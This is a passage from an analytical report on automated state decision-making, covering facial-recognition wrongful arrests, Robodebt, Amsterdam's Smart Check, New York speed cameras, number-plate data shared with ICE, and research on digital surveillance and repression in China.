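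In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer in Southampton, for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. In Wilding's account, several checks failed in turn. The photograph that matched dated from 2021, when Choudhury was attacked on a night out and police mistook him for a suspect. They released him without charge but kept the picture. Thames Valley Police said its officers had compared the images themselves before the arrest, so human reviewers had approved the match. Nobody established that he had been at work on the day of the burglary. He spent ten hours in a cell before his interview, where he says the officers laughed at how little he resembled the suspect.

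In another British case, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongly arrested for stalking offences. He had been 32nd on the list of candidates. In the laboratory's test, the right person never ranked below second when the software found them. The test used clear pictures, and a bad image could push the right person further down, but an officer who picks the 32nd candidate still needs a reason to rule out the 31 better matches.

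The first widely reported American case began with the theft of five watches from a Detroit shop in 2018. Kashmir Hill described it in a 2020 *New York Times* article, *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*. State police ran a facial recognition search on a still from the shop's video, and the software returned Robert Williams's driving licence photograph. They sent Detroit police a form stating that the result was a lead and not probable cause. Detectives put the photograph in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor, who had watched the same video but had not been in the shop, and she picked Williams. A magistrate approved a warrant, and police arrested him at home in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours.

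The line-up was mostly a second comparison of the same two pictures, though it looked like independent confirmation. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based solely on a facial recognition search, or on a line-up that directly followed one.

In Fargo, North Dakota, police were looking for a woman who used a false military identity card to withdraw money from banks. Face recognition software suggested Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. According to the local broadcaster WDAY, a detective looked at her social media and driving licence pictures and judged that her face, build and hair matched the suspect's. Lipps says the Fargo police did not contact her before US marshals arrested her in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in a Tennessee jail as a fugitive before officers took her to North Dakota. Her bank records showed that she had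 been in Tennessee, more than 1,000 miles away, at the time of the frauds, and she was released on Christmas Eve. She was held for more than five months because a warrant from another state led to detention without bail, whereas a false match at a camera van in London can mean a five-minute stop.

In June 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a lawsuit over an arrest in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. Police there had arrested a man named Dillon on suspicion of trying to lure a child away from a McDonald's. He told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they used a facial recognition match as the key evidence against his alibi, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Police guidance instead requires officers to use other evidence to test the match. The authorities later cleared Dillon, and the police have yet to answer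 the lawsuit's claims at trial.

Most of the arrested people had evidence of where they had been, and checking it before the arrest would have taken much less effort than detaining them. Requiring this check would have helped in these cases whatever the software's error rate.

### Why the cases do not give a rate

CBS News counted over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in the United States in recent years. The count covers cases that became public, usually because someone sued. People can be arrested without learning that software picked them out. Choudhury found out a week later, and only because he had complained. Others may have accepted a caution or pleaded guilty to something they did not do, so their cases would not be counted as errors.

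The number of searches is no easier to establish, because American police forces have no common duty to report them. A dozen known errors could be nearly all of them or a small fraction. If one British search in 10,000 led to a wrongful arrest, the 291,341 searches in the latest year would have produced about 29. Wilding found two public cases and two solicitors working on other claims, which fits that rate but also a much lower one. The forces' report of no wrongful arrests from the national database is also weak evidence, because officers who do not log a search cannot trace an arrest back to it.

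The cases show that trained reviewers can approve a wrong match, that a line-up can repeat the software's mistake, and that officers sometimes trust a match over an alibi. To calculate an error rate, police forces would have to record each search, which candidate the officers pursued, what they did and how the case ended. Scotland's count of useful leads shows that part of this is feasible. An auditor could then check a random sample of arrests that began with a search to see whether police had the right person.

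### Whether witnesses do worse

Police also arrest innocent people when they rely on eyewitnesses, so a fair assessment would compare the software's errors with those of the methods it replaces. The Innocence Project, an American legal charity, finds that mistaken eyewitness identification contributed to about 69 percent of the convictions in its records that DNA evidence later overturned. These cases are also selected, mostly rapes and murders in which the culprit left biological traces, so they don't give an error rate either.

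No study seems to have compared wrongful arrests that start with a facial recognition search with those that start with a witness. In the closest experiment, *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips et al., 2018), people and software judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The best software did about as well as trained forensic examiners and much better than students, and one examiner combined with the best software did better than two examiners together. That supports the Home Office's model of software plus a trained reviewer. But the participants had both photographs in front of them, while a witness has to remember a face.

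Such a comparison would also have to account for investigations that use both. Police who suspect someone because of a fingerprint or a tip have no particular reason to expect that person to look like the culprit, so a witness will often clear the suspect if they are innocent. A search of 19 million photographs picks out innocent people because they look like the culprit, so a witness is more likely to make the same mistake as the software. A larger database makes this worse because it is likely to contain a closer lookalike. Researchers could test the effect by staging thefts in front of witnesses and a camera and leaving the thief out of the database. They could then compare how often witnesses choose the software's top candidate with how often they choose an innocent suspect whom police found another way.

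## Inquiries into automated welfare, traffic and number-plate enforcement

A facial recognition search starts with a crime and a picture, but welfare and traffic agencies often check everyone on a benefit roll or everyone who drives down a road, even without any sign that they have broken a rule. In these systems, a small change to the method can affect hundreds of thousands of people.

### Australia's Robodebt

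Australia pays income support fortnightly, based on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Recipients report their earnings, and the tax office separately records what employers paid them over the year. The Department of Human Services used to compare the two and find about 300,000 discrepancies a year. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, Glenn (2017), explains in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* that staff investigated only the riskiest 20,000 or so, because an officer had to read each file, contact the recipient and, if necessary, make the employer provide details of the payments.

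In 2015 the government approved a cheaper method, later known as Robodebt. Recipients were asked to explain a discrepancy themselves. If they did not reply, or left gaps, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period the employer had given, which was often the whole year.

Suppose someone claims benefits while out of work for the first 13 fortnights of a year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the other 13. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year. Averaging turns that into A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the system calculates a debt for under-reported income and issues a demand for repayment. The debt is false even though both the tax record and the person's own reports are right. Such debts also had no legal basis, because the law set benefits by actual fortnightly income.

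Officers had once reviewed 20,000 discrepancies a year. From July 2015, staff applied the new method by hand and processed 100,000, without having to collect evidence from employers. In September 2016, the online system began sending 20,000 notices a week. The department planned about 783,000 interventions for 2016–17.

A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023. According to its overview, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), the 20,000 files reviewed by hand each year had probably already yielded most of the money owed. Officers had been checking the cases most likely to involve a real debt, and the software extended the checks to the rest, where real debts were less common. Recipients had to prove earnings from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips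 for six months. The department left its compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would respond online.

A 2015 pilot had shown that only about 40 percent of recipients would make contact. According to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Commission concluded that 60 percent of planned interventions would therefore end in debts that were probably inaccurate. The government went ahead, and by late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. The department could add a 10 percent penalty, deduct money from current benefits and seize tax refunds. The Commission learned of a number of people with alleged debts who had died by suicide.

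Glenn's 2017 investigation nevertheless found the debts accurate, "based on the information which is available to DHS at the time". About 20 percent of the people the department contacted turned out to owe nothing, about the same share as under the manual process, and Glenn objected to critics who called this an error rate. But the comparison with the manual process made the new system look better than it was. An officer who lacked evidence had to get it from the employer, whereas the software treated a failure to reply as grounds for a debt. The 20 percent would therefore have left out false debts against people who never replied.

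The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017, and that another had misled a second department in 2015 during preparation of the proposal for ministers. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred to it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law, but the proposal that reached Cabinet did not mention averaging.

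Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Tribunal members cancelled some debts because averaging alone could not prove them, but the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the department corrected the individual cases without changing the system. The department conceded in 2019, after two recipients went to the Federal Court. The government then refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.75 billion in debts. The court approved a further A$475 million in compensation in June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The budget package that contained the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion.

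Robodebt's failure shows that the officers whose work it automated had both limited the number of cases and corrected mistakes in them. An agency that automates such work loses both safeguards unless it replaces them. Robodebt was a crude tool, so its failure is not evidence against accurate ones.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam city staff began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019, aiming to make it accurate and fair. The national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that led the cabinet to resign in 2021. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) draws on access to several versions of the model.

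In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The Smart Check algorithm was meant to take over the caseworker's first sorting, flag fewer people and be right more often. It used 15 facts, such as assets and past benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Investigators would still check every flag, and another employee would make the final decision, according to the Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the public register of government algorithms.

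Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on 3,400 past investigations and tested it for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the first model's results for Dutch citizens and others.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
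| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model appears unfair to non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and to Dutch applicants in the last. The rows conflict because the two groups have different base rates. The figures imply that about 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in the data counted as worth investigating, compared with 47 percent of the Dutch ones. When base rates differ this much, reducing the gap on one measure tends to widen it on another. The base rates are also open to doubt because they come from past caseworkers' judgments about whom to investigate and what counted as a problem.

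The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, giving less weight to past errors by applicants with non-Western nationalities and more to those by applicants with Western ones, after which the gap nearly disappeared. In internal tests the model was also 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

These gains did not last when the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were right about as often as theirs. The bias also reversed, and the model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than others.

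Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra flags to the threshold. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, a far larger share than among ordinary applicants, so a threshold that suited the training data was too low in practice. Raising the threshold would have been easy. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If the model flagged a tenth of the applications and was wrong half the time, it made about 80 false flags. A 22 percent gap would then mean roughly 44 women and 36 men were wrongly flagged, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

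The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing. In November 2023 the city's head of social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, ended the pilot instead, and later said an algorithm that showed "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city had spent about €500,000. Caseworkers resumed the sorting, although the city's own analysis had found that they too wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, described this as choosing a process with biases of its own.

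A committee representing welfare recipients had called for an end to the experiment in March 2022. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so running an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. Supporters could answer that caseworkers already read every application, so the model didn't screen anyone new. But more applicants ended up under investigation in the pilot, which supported the committee's case. Amsterdam found this out by comparing the model with its caseworkers, and it was willing to stop. Australia's government had carried on despite a clearer warning from its own pilot.

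### New York's speed cameras

New York City's speed cameras check far more people than either welfare system, and the case for them is much stronger. The state legislature allowed them in 20 school zones in 2013, 140 in 2014 and 750 in 2019, and let them run around the clock from August 2022. By the end of 2023 the city had more than 2,200 cameras.

*New York City Automated Speed Enforcement Program* (2024), a report by the city's transport department (NYC DOT), describes how the city enforces speed limits with cameras. Radar measures each car's speed, and the camera photographs any car going more than ten miles an hour over the limit. A technician checks the pictures, and the city sends the registered owner a $50 fine, with $25 more for late payment. The fine adds no points to a driving licence and does not affect insurance. A speeding ticket from a police officer costs $90 to $600 plus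 an $88 surcharge, and adds 4 to 11 points.

Streets that got cameras in 2022 had 14 percent fewer injuries and deaths between 2021 and 2023 than similar streets without them. The city counts injuries and deaths together, so the figure doesn't show the effect on deaths alone. Extending the hours to nights and weekends led to 9 percent fewer injuries at those times, compared with streets without cameras. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deployment of Fixed Speed Cameras in New York City Reduced Traffic Crashes* (2025) reports that a separate study of the expansion between 2019 and 2021 found 14 percent fewer crashes.

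The law requires the city to put cameras where speeding and crashes are worst, so, as in Croydon, some improvement was likely even without them. The comparison streets correct for much of this, but not all of it if they had better records beforehand. Citywide traffic deaths fell from 276 in fiscal year 2024 to 211 in fiscal year 2025, according to the City of New York's *Mayor's Management Report*. The city was also adding red-light cameras and lowering speed limits, so speed cameras can explain only part of the fall.

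The Sanders Firm, a New York law firm, counted about 7.5 million tickets and more than $320 million in fines since the cameras began running around the clock. But the average camera location now issues 94 percent fewer tickets a day than at the start, because most drivers slow down after one or two. Part of the fall may not reflect slower driving, since a car with an unreadable plate gets no ticket, and Streetsblog NYC's *DOT to Albany* (2025) called for more action against such plates. About a quarter of ticketed vehicles still receive three or more tickets a year, so a flat $50 fine does not deter everyone.

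One objection to perfect enforcement is that penalties designed for rare detection become excessive when detection is nearly certain. New York partly addressed this by lowering the fine when it raised the chance of a penalty, and it allows drivers ten miles an hour of leeway.

The city also argues that cameras are fairer than officers, because a camera does not photograph the driver and cannot single people out by race or gender. That is a sound argument about the moment of detection, but it does not establish who is fined. Bias could still enter through the choice of streets, although the city says it has spread cameras across every neighbourhood. A flat fine also takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. A proper test would compare the drivers who speed on a set of roads with those whom cameras and officers ticket there.

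Police speeding tickets fell by 39 percent from 2019 and had not recovered by the time of the city's report. If cameras replaced some of those stops, some drivers received a letter instead of being stopped by an armed officer. But the pandemic could also explain the fall, and millions of camera tickets went to drivers whom no officer would have stopped.

### Number-plate readers and immigration enforcement

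Police in the United States adopted number-plate readers for purposes as widely accepted as stopping speeding. A roadside camera photographs every passing car, and software reads the plate and instantly compares it with "hotlists" of wanted vehicles. *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026), by EFF, a digital-rights group that opposes face recognition, lists stolen cars and missing people among the hotlist categories. The system also stores each record for weeks, so officers can later look up where a car has been.

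Flock Safety runs the best-known network. Its cameras were in more than 5,000 communities when 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed that local police were searching the network for the immigration agency ICE, which had no contract of its own. Flock marketed the cameras mainly to small towns, for dealing with crimes like carjacking and finding missing people.

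Immigration searches reached the data by several routes.

- Local officers search on ICE's behalf. In New York, police logged reasons such as "Immigration (civil/administrative)" for drivers suspected of no crime, according to the campaign group S.T.O.P.
- Officers elsewhere search through the shared network. Virginia's police and sheriffs had said they would not use their systems for immigration enforcement, but other agencies ran nearly 3,000 such searches on the state's network in 12 months, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project.
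- A national hotlist, which many departments check automatically, includes vehicles linked to people whom ICE is looking for, according to EFF.
- Cameras that school districts in Texas installed feed the same database. Keierleber's *Local Police Aid ICE by Tapping School Cameras Amid Trump's Immigration Crackdown* found immigration searches in the schools' logs.

On Florida's Treasure Coast, number-plate searches for immigration enforcement rose from none in early 2025 to 216 in the first three months of 2026, according to *Florida police ramp up use of Flock license plate readers for ICE* (2026), published by Ban the Cams, a site that opposes the cameras. The search logs measure how far this use has spread, not how many people ICE detained. They may also undercount these searches, because officers sometimes give a vague reason or none.

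The data spread without any improvement in the cameras and, in many places, without a new vote. ICE has cooperation agreements with state and local police in more than 2,300 jurisdictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants* (2026). Each agreement can give ICE access to plate data without its own contract with Flock. Data can also spread by accident. In San Diego, Flock admitted that a faulty setting had opened the police department's records to other forces in California (Kaste, NPR, 2025).

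A search that finds someone with a deportation order has made a correct match, and defenders can argue that it helps enforce immigration law, but neither point settles who may authorise the search. Kaste reports that police in some sanctuary states, which limit cooperation with ICE, may be sharing data illegally. In those states the search could be wrongful under state law even if federal law permits the arrest. Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026) reports that residents in several cities now want the cameras removed. A town that removes them also loses whatever help they gave with stolen cars.

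Police value number-plate cameras for solving crimes, but it is hard to measure how much they help, because a case in which a camera provided a clue might have been solved without it. A better test would compare how many car thefts and robberies police solve in towns that install cameras and in similar towns that install them later.

Individual plate misreads are easier to document than their total number. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court considered a 2009 stop in which a plate reader had misread one digit on Denise Green's plate and matched it to a stolen vehicle. Reading the plate by eye would have prevented the stop, but officers did not check it properly before they ordered Green out at gunpoint and handcuffed her. The court held that a jury could find the stop unreasonable.

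### Why a fine differs from a suspicion

The table compares the four systems on the points that decide whether wide checking is tolerable.

| | Errors | Penalty | Appeal | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Very common: 76% of people processed by January 2017 had debts based on averaging | Debts often in the thousands of dollars, a 10% penalty, seized tax refunds | Possible, but notices did not explain the debt and the department did not apply rulings to other cases | Cabinet approved a proposal that did not mention averaging |
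| Smart Check | Flags right about as often as caseworkers' | Investigation and delayed payments | Staff reviewed each flag before any decision | City council informed the month the pilot was due to start; recipients' committee opposed |
| Speed cameras | Rare, according to the city | $50 | Hearing online, by post or in person | State legislature voted on each expansion |
| Number-plate readers | Known only from individual cases | From nothing to an armed stop, arrest or deportation | Little chance, since drivers rarely learn of a search | Local approval, often for crime-fighting, with wider use added later |

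Speed cameras do best on every point, partly because they make few errors and partly because each error does little harm. If one camera ticket in 1,000 were wrong, 7.5 million tickets would include 7,500 errors, costing owners $375,000 in total if nobody contested them. If one plate alert in 1,000 led to a stop like Green's, the same number of alerts would lead police to hold 7,500 innocent people at gunpoint. The more harm an error would do, the more certain officials should be before acting on a flag, so an error rate that is acceptable for a fine may be far too high for an arrest.

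The two kinds of system also provide different evidence. Radar measures speed, which is the whole offence. A plate match shows only where a car was, so someone still has to infer who was driving and whether that person did anything wrong, and either inference can be wrong. New York fines the owner whoever was driving, so it does not have to identify the driver. The city knowingly penalises some people who were not speeding, which is tolerable for a $50 fine but would be intolerable for a criminal conviction.

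Drivers can also avoid a speeding fine by slowing down. A Robodebt recipient could not change how an employer had reported income five years earlier, and an immigrant without legal status cannot avoid a plate search by driving carefully. Speeders are numerous and include many voters, who can press legislators to change a rule they find oppressive, while non-citizens generally cannot vote.

New York law also bars the city from using speed-camera footage for anything else without a warrant or subpoena, so the legislators who expanded the programme knew what they were approving. States could bring number-plate readers much closer to this standard by listing the permitted uses, requiring officers to confirm each match by eye, and making police delete records of cars that are not on a hotlist. Virginia has begun to limit data sharing by law. Police would probably resist the deletion rule most,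 because much of the value of stored records comes from searches that nobody planned when the cameras were installed.

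## Comparative research on surveillance and repression

People who received Robodebt notices could take their government to court, and New York's legislators voted on each expansion of the speed cameras. Political scientists have mostly studied surveillance in states without such checks. They study how repression, the coercion a government uses to stay in power, changes when the government can identify its opponents more precisely. Some expect less violence because the government no longer has to punish people at random, while others expect more repression because it has become easier.

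### Punishing without information

An army that knows rebels are hiding in a town, but not who they are, can shell the town or leave it alone. Shelling kills innocent people and gives residents less reason to stay loyal, since loyal residents are no safer than rebels. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, adds that mass repression can damage the economy, bring international sanctions and split the ruling elite. A government that can find the rebels therefore has strong reasons to leave everyone else alone.

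*State Security, Information, and Repression* (Dimitrov and Sassoon, 2014), cited by Xu, compares two dictatorships, communist Bulgaria and Ba'thist Iraq. In Bulgaria, the security service collected detailed information on individuals, and surveillance and targeted punishment replaced mass repression. The Iraqi regime had less information about its citizens. But Iraq also fought major wars and ethnic insurgencies, so information may not be the main reason repression differed between the two countries.

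Gohdes (2020), in *Repression Technology*, tested the argument within one country, Syria, during its civil war. Internet access helps an opposition to organise, but it lets the state read messages and work out who is involved. Gohdes compared internet access with killings across areas and over time, separating killings aimed at particular people from untargeted ones. In earlier work on the same war, Gohdes used machine learning to make this distinction in over 60,000 records of killings by the regime. More access was associated with more targeted killing, and restrictions were associated with more untargeted killing.

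The pattern fits the argument, but it does not prove that missing information caused the untargeted killing. The government controlled access, and shutdowns coincided with much heavier violence, especially where opposition forces were challenging the army. A commander about to shell a district might cut its internet so that residents could not warn each other, in which case the blackout and the shelling would both result from the same decision.

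Killing can also become more targeted without decreasing. Gohdes (2023), in *Repression in the Digital Age*, finds that internet access supports targeted violence particularly in parts of society the state could not previously reach. Better information probably exposed some people there to violence they would otherwise have escaped.

Governments willing to use enough violence may not need precision. In a meta-analysis of repression, Zhukov (2023) finds that violence provokes opponents up to a threshold and suppresses them beyond it. Zhukov also describes a trade-off between reducing government violence and preserving civil liberties. The information argument implies a similar trade-off, since a state that kills fewer people because it knows more about them has to watch more of them.

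### When repression gets cheaper

The rival argument resembles the one about the falling price of surveillance, but it concerns a government looking for opponents instead of police looking for suspects. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu 2020) models it as a game between one authoritarian government and one opposition group.

The government decides how much effort to put into stopping the group before it can organise, for instance by monitoring and censoring people, while the group decides how much effort to put into protests and strikes. Neither sees the other's choice before making its own. More effort by the government makes it more likely to stop the group early. If that fails, more effort by the group makes it more likely to bring the government down. The government wants to keep power and the group wants to remove it, each as easily as possible.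 Better technology makes effort easier for both sides, because activists can use phones to organise and police can use them to track activists.

In the simplest version, each side's effort equals its chance of success. If *t* is the level of technology, *r* the government's effort and *p* the group's, the government's best choice is *r* = *t* × *p* and the group's is *p* = *t* × (1 − *r*). Solving the two equations together gives the results in the table.

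| Technology level (*t*) | Chance the government stops the group early (*r*) | Chance the group wins if it gets organised (*p*) | Chance the government falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 8% |

In the table, repression rises with each technological advance. The government represses more because the technology makes repression easier and because it expects a better-equipped opposition to try harder. Dragu and Lupu find that it represses more even if the technology helps only the opposition. The opposition's effort rises at first, then falls as people decide that organising isn't worth the trouble when the state will probably stop them. Advances therefore endanger the government at first but later protect it.

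The model also gives reason for caution when state violence declines. Governments commit their worst violence mostly after protests have begun, and tend to rely on surveillance and censorship before then. If police shoot fewer protesters, it may be because there are fewer protests. Dragu and Lupu suggest that better prevention could partly explain why violent abuses have declined around the world.

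The model does not include accuracy. The government can choose only how much to repress, and it never punishes the wrong person. Repression also never creates new opponents, although the information argument depends on it doing so. The model therefore supports the claim that cheaper tools lead to more repression when cost is a government's only reason to hold back. It does not show whether precise tools lead to more repression than imprecise tools that cost the same.

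### China's surveillance programme

Xu starts from a different premise, that stable dictatorships rarely use mass violence from day to day. When they can't tell committed opponents from people who are mildly unhappy, they spend money on services for everyone, so that the mildly unhappy have less reason to join a protest. Once they can identify the committed opponents, arresting them is cheaper. In this theory, targeted arrests replace welfare spending, and citizens end up worse off.

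Xu tested the theory on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the staggered introduction of a police surveillance programme called the Golden Shield Project. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks at hotels, internet cafés and stations. When someone on a blacklist of petitioners (people who take complaints to higher authorities) booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the trip. About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished this phase by 2005, and Xu compared their counties with the rest.

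Security spending rose by 11.6 percent more in the early counties by one estimate and by 3.6 percent more by another, and the true effect is probably in between. Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in those counties. The shortfall in public services was about 60 percent larger than the rise in security spending, so a tighter budget alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

A second phase added street cameras in 660 pilot counties, in waves completed in 2008, 2010 and 2012. Xu matched the counties with a US congressional commission's database of political prisoners, which had usable records of 4,531 detentions between 2006 and 2017. Pilot counties recorded about 0.1 more detentions a year than others. The average county recorded 0.13, so political detentions almost doubled. The result held when Xu excluded Tibet, Xinjiang and Beijing, where repression is heaviest.

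The increase is about 60 more recorded detentions a year across all the pilot counties. The true number could be much higher, because the database relies on cases that human rights groups learned about. About 82 percent of the detentions were for political offences such as association and speech, so the police were finding people the government considered offenders.

The evidence has gaps. Security budgets also pay for ordinary policing, and the spending data end in 2007, two years after the first phase finished. The ministry had commended the 40 early prefectures for their work, and police departments that met its deadline may have been getting larger budgets anyway. Xu's second method partly accounts for this.

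The difference in detentions had also disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that people had learned to hide. Other counties may also have installed their own cameras, since the pilots were meant to demonstrate the system to them. Chen and Zhan argue in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance* that monitoring in China makes people follow everyday rules, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it.

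Surveillance may also have a larger effect through deterrence than through arrests. In later research on China, described in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), Xu finds that digital surveillance deters people from taking part in politics. Xu argues that it can expand quickly without much resistance because people hardly notice it.

### Facial recognition and protest

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied what Chinese police bought and what happened to protest afterwards. They combined 9,267 reports of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records, including about 28,000 police contracts with facial recognition firms.

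Beraja and colleagues found that police in China bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest. A rise of one standard deviation in unrest led to a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in purchases. Simply comparing police purchases with unrest would not show whether the technology reduces unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest on days when there is unrest elsewhere in China. They tested whether weather that usually encourages unrest had less effect where police already owned more facial recognition. They also used non-police AI purchases as a check.

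A stock of police AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by half. Cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies also made no clear difference, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments. The one-quarter estimate is only marginally significant in some versions of the analysis, while the result for AI combined with cameras is stronger.

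Beraja and colleagues measured unrest, not arrests or injuries. Protests may have become rarer because police detained the organisers, or because people saw the cameras and stayed at home. Both explanations would fit Dragu and Lupu's model, and neither would show up in a count of protesters beaten by police. Police departments also hired fewer officers a year after buying the software, and a larger share of the new hires worked at desks. This supports the argument about cost, since a force that needs fewer officers can watch people more cheaply.

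### The Xinjiang platform

Xinjiang, in north-western China, is home to the Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslim peoples. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which pools surveillance data and flags people as potential threats. Officials then decide whether to send them to "political education" camps.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture is the best evidence in Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) of how flags led to detention. Radio Free Asia's *China Big Data Program Identifies Uyghurs for 'Arbitrary' Detention* reports that its Uyghur Service supplied the list in late 2018. South China Morning Post's *China's big data policing platform arbitrarily targets Uygurs* reports that the detentions took place between 2016 and 2018 and that the recorded reasons included being "born after the 1980s" and having "complex social ties".

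Other people drew the authorities' attention by phoning relatives abroad, having no fixed address or repeatedly switching off their phones. About 10 percent of those on the list were detained for terrorism or extremism, according to The Jakarta Post's *Big data turbocharged repression in China's Xinjiang* (2020). For many, the recorded reason was simply that the platform had flagged them.

The list is strong evidence that officials treated a flag as grounds for detention, and that much of the flagged behaviour was legal. But it covers only people detained in one prefecture, so it cannot show how many flagged people officials left alone, or how often the platform was wrong. It also cannot show whether officials would have detained the same people without the software, perhaps by relying on neighbours' reports. Human Rights Watch has withheld the full list to protect the person who supplied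 it, so outsiders cannot check the percentages.

Even with those limits, the case undermines the contrast between targeted and indiscriminate repression. The platform flagged people individually, but for reasons such as being born after the 1980s, which applies to a large part of any population. Officials also reviewed the flags before acting, the safeguard the British Home Office relies on for face searches. A more accurate platform would have been better at spotting switched-off phones, but it would not have spared the people officials had decided to treat as suspects for switching them off.

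### States with courts and elections

Xu limits the theory to stable dictatorships, partly because elected leaders can learn what people think from votes, newspapers and open protest. They can also lose a surveillance power once the public hears about it. Congress restricted the government's collection of phone records after Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the agency's surveillance programmes in 2013. Police who jail a peaceful critic in a democracy also have to justify it to a judge.

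In Dragu and Lupu's model, legal limits that make repression harder have the opposite effect of better technology, so the government represses less and people protest more. That supports strict rules on surveillance, but only where courts enforce them. Even after a court settlement, ICE's New York office went back to detaining nearly everyone.

Elections alone offer weaker protection. In 2004 Venezuela's elected president, Hugo Chávez, obtained the names of several million voters who had tried to remove him from office, and his government circulated the list through the bureaucracy in a simple software program. Research that Xu cites found that the voters on the list lost about 5 percent of their earnings and that their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. The list was probably very accurate because these voters had identified themselves.

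*Digital Repression*, an overview in the journal *Global Policy*, describes a European Parliament inquiry into spyware that covered the EU members Greece, Spain, Poland, Hungary and Cyprus. Spyware is among the most precise forms of surveillance because an official has to choose each phone. The inquiry shows that such tools are used even in democracies with courts and a free press, and that parliaments there can investigate them in public.

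Some of the Chinese findings could plausibly apply in democracies, even where nobody is arrested for speech. Police anywhere may buy cameras after a riot, and people may skip a march if they think the police will record their faces. Chinese suppliers may also spread the tools abroad. Beraja and colleagues found that firms became about three times as likely to start exporting after winning police contracts that followed local unrest.

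Newer research has not necessarily tested this outside China. *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance* (Chen and Zhan, 2025) reports two experiments, also in China, on how over 2,000 respondents reacted to increasingly intrusive measures. Britain would be a good place for a test because its police forces adopted live facial recognition in different years. Researchers could use Xu's method to compare attendance and arrests at demonstrations before and after each force began using it. If attendance fell where police adopted the cameras but arrests did not rise, that would suggest surveillance was deterring lawful protest.

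## The claim that capable AI will make state power more humane

Most of the tools described so far do one narrow job, such as matching a face or scoring a defendant. Recent AI systems can read a whole case file, draft a decision and answer a complaint about it. Some scholars, technologists and police leaders expect systems like these to make democratic states treat people better.

### What the optimists expect

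The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) that algorithms can remove "noise", or variation between decisions that ought to be the same, and counteract bias, although they can also perpetuate discrimination present in their data. His essay *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (Blog of the APA, 2023) blames New York judges' mistakes with the riskiest defendants on "current offense bias", which means giving the present charge too much weight. He also compares a system in which the result depends on the judge to a lottery, according to *Using Algorithms in Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2023). If lives are at stake and an algorithm reduces both noise and bias, Sunstein thinks the moral case for using it looks "really strong".

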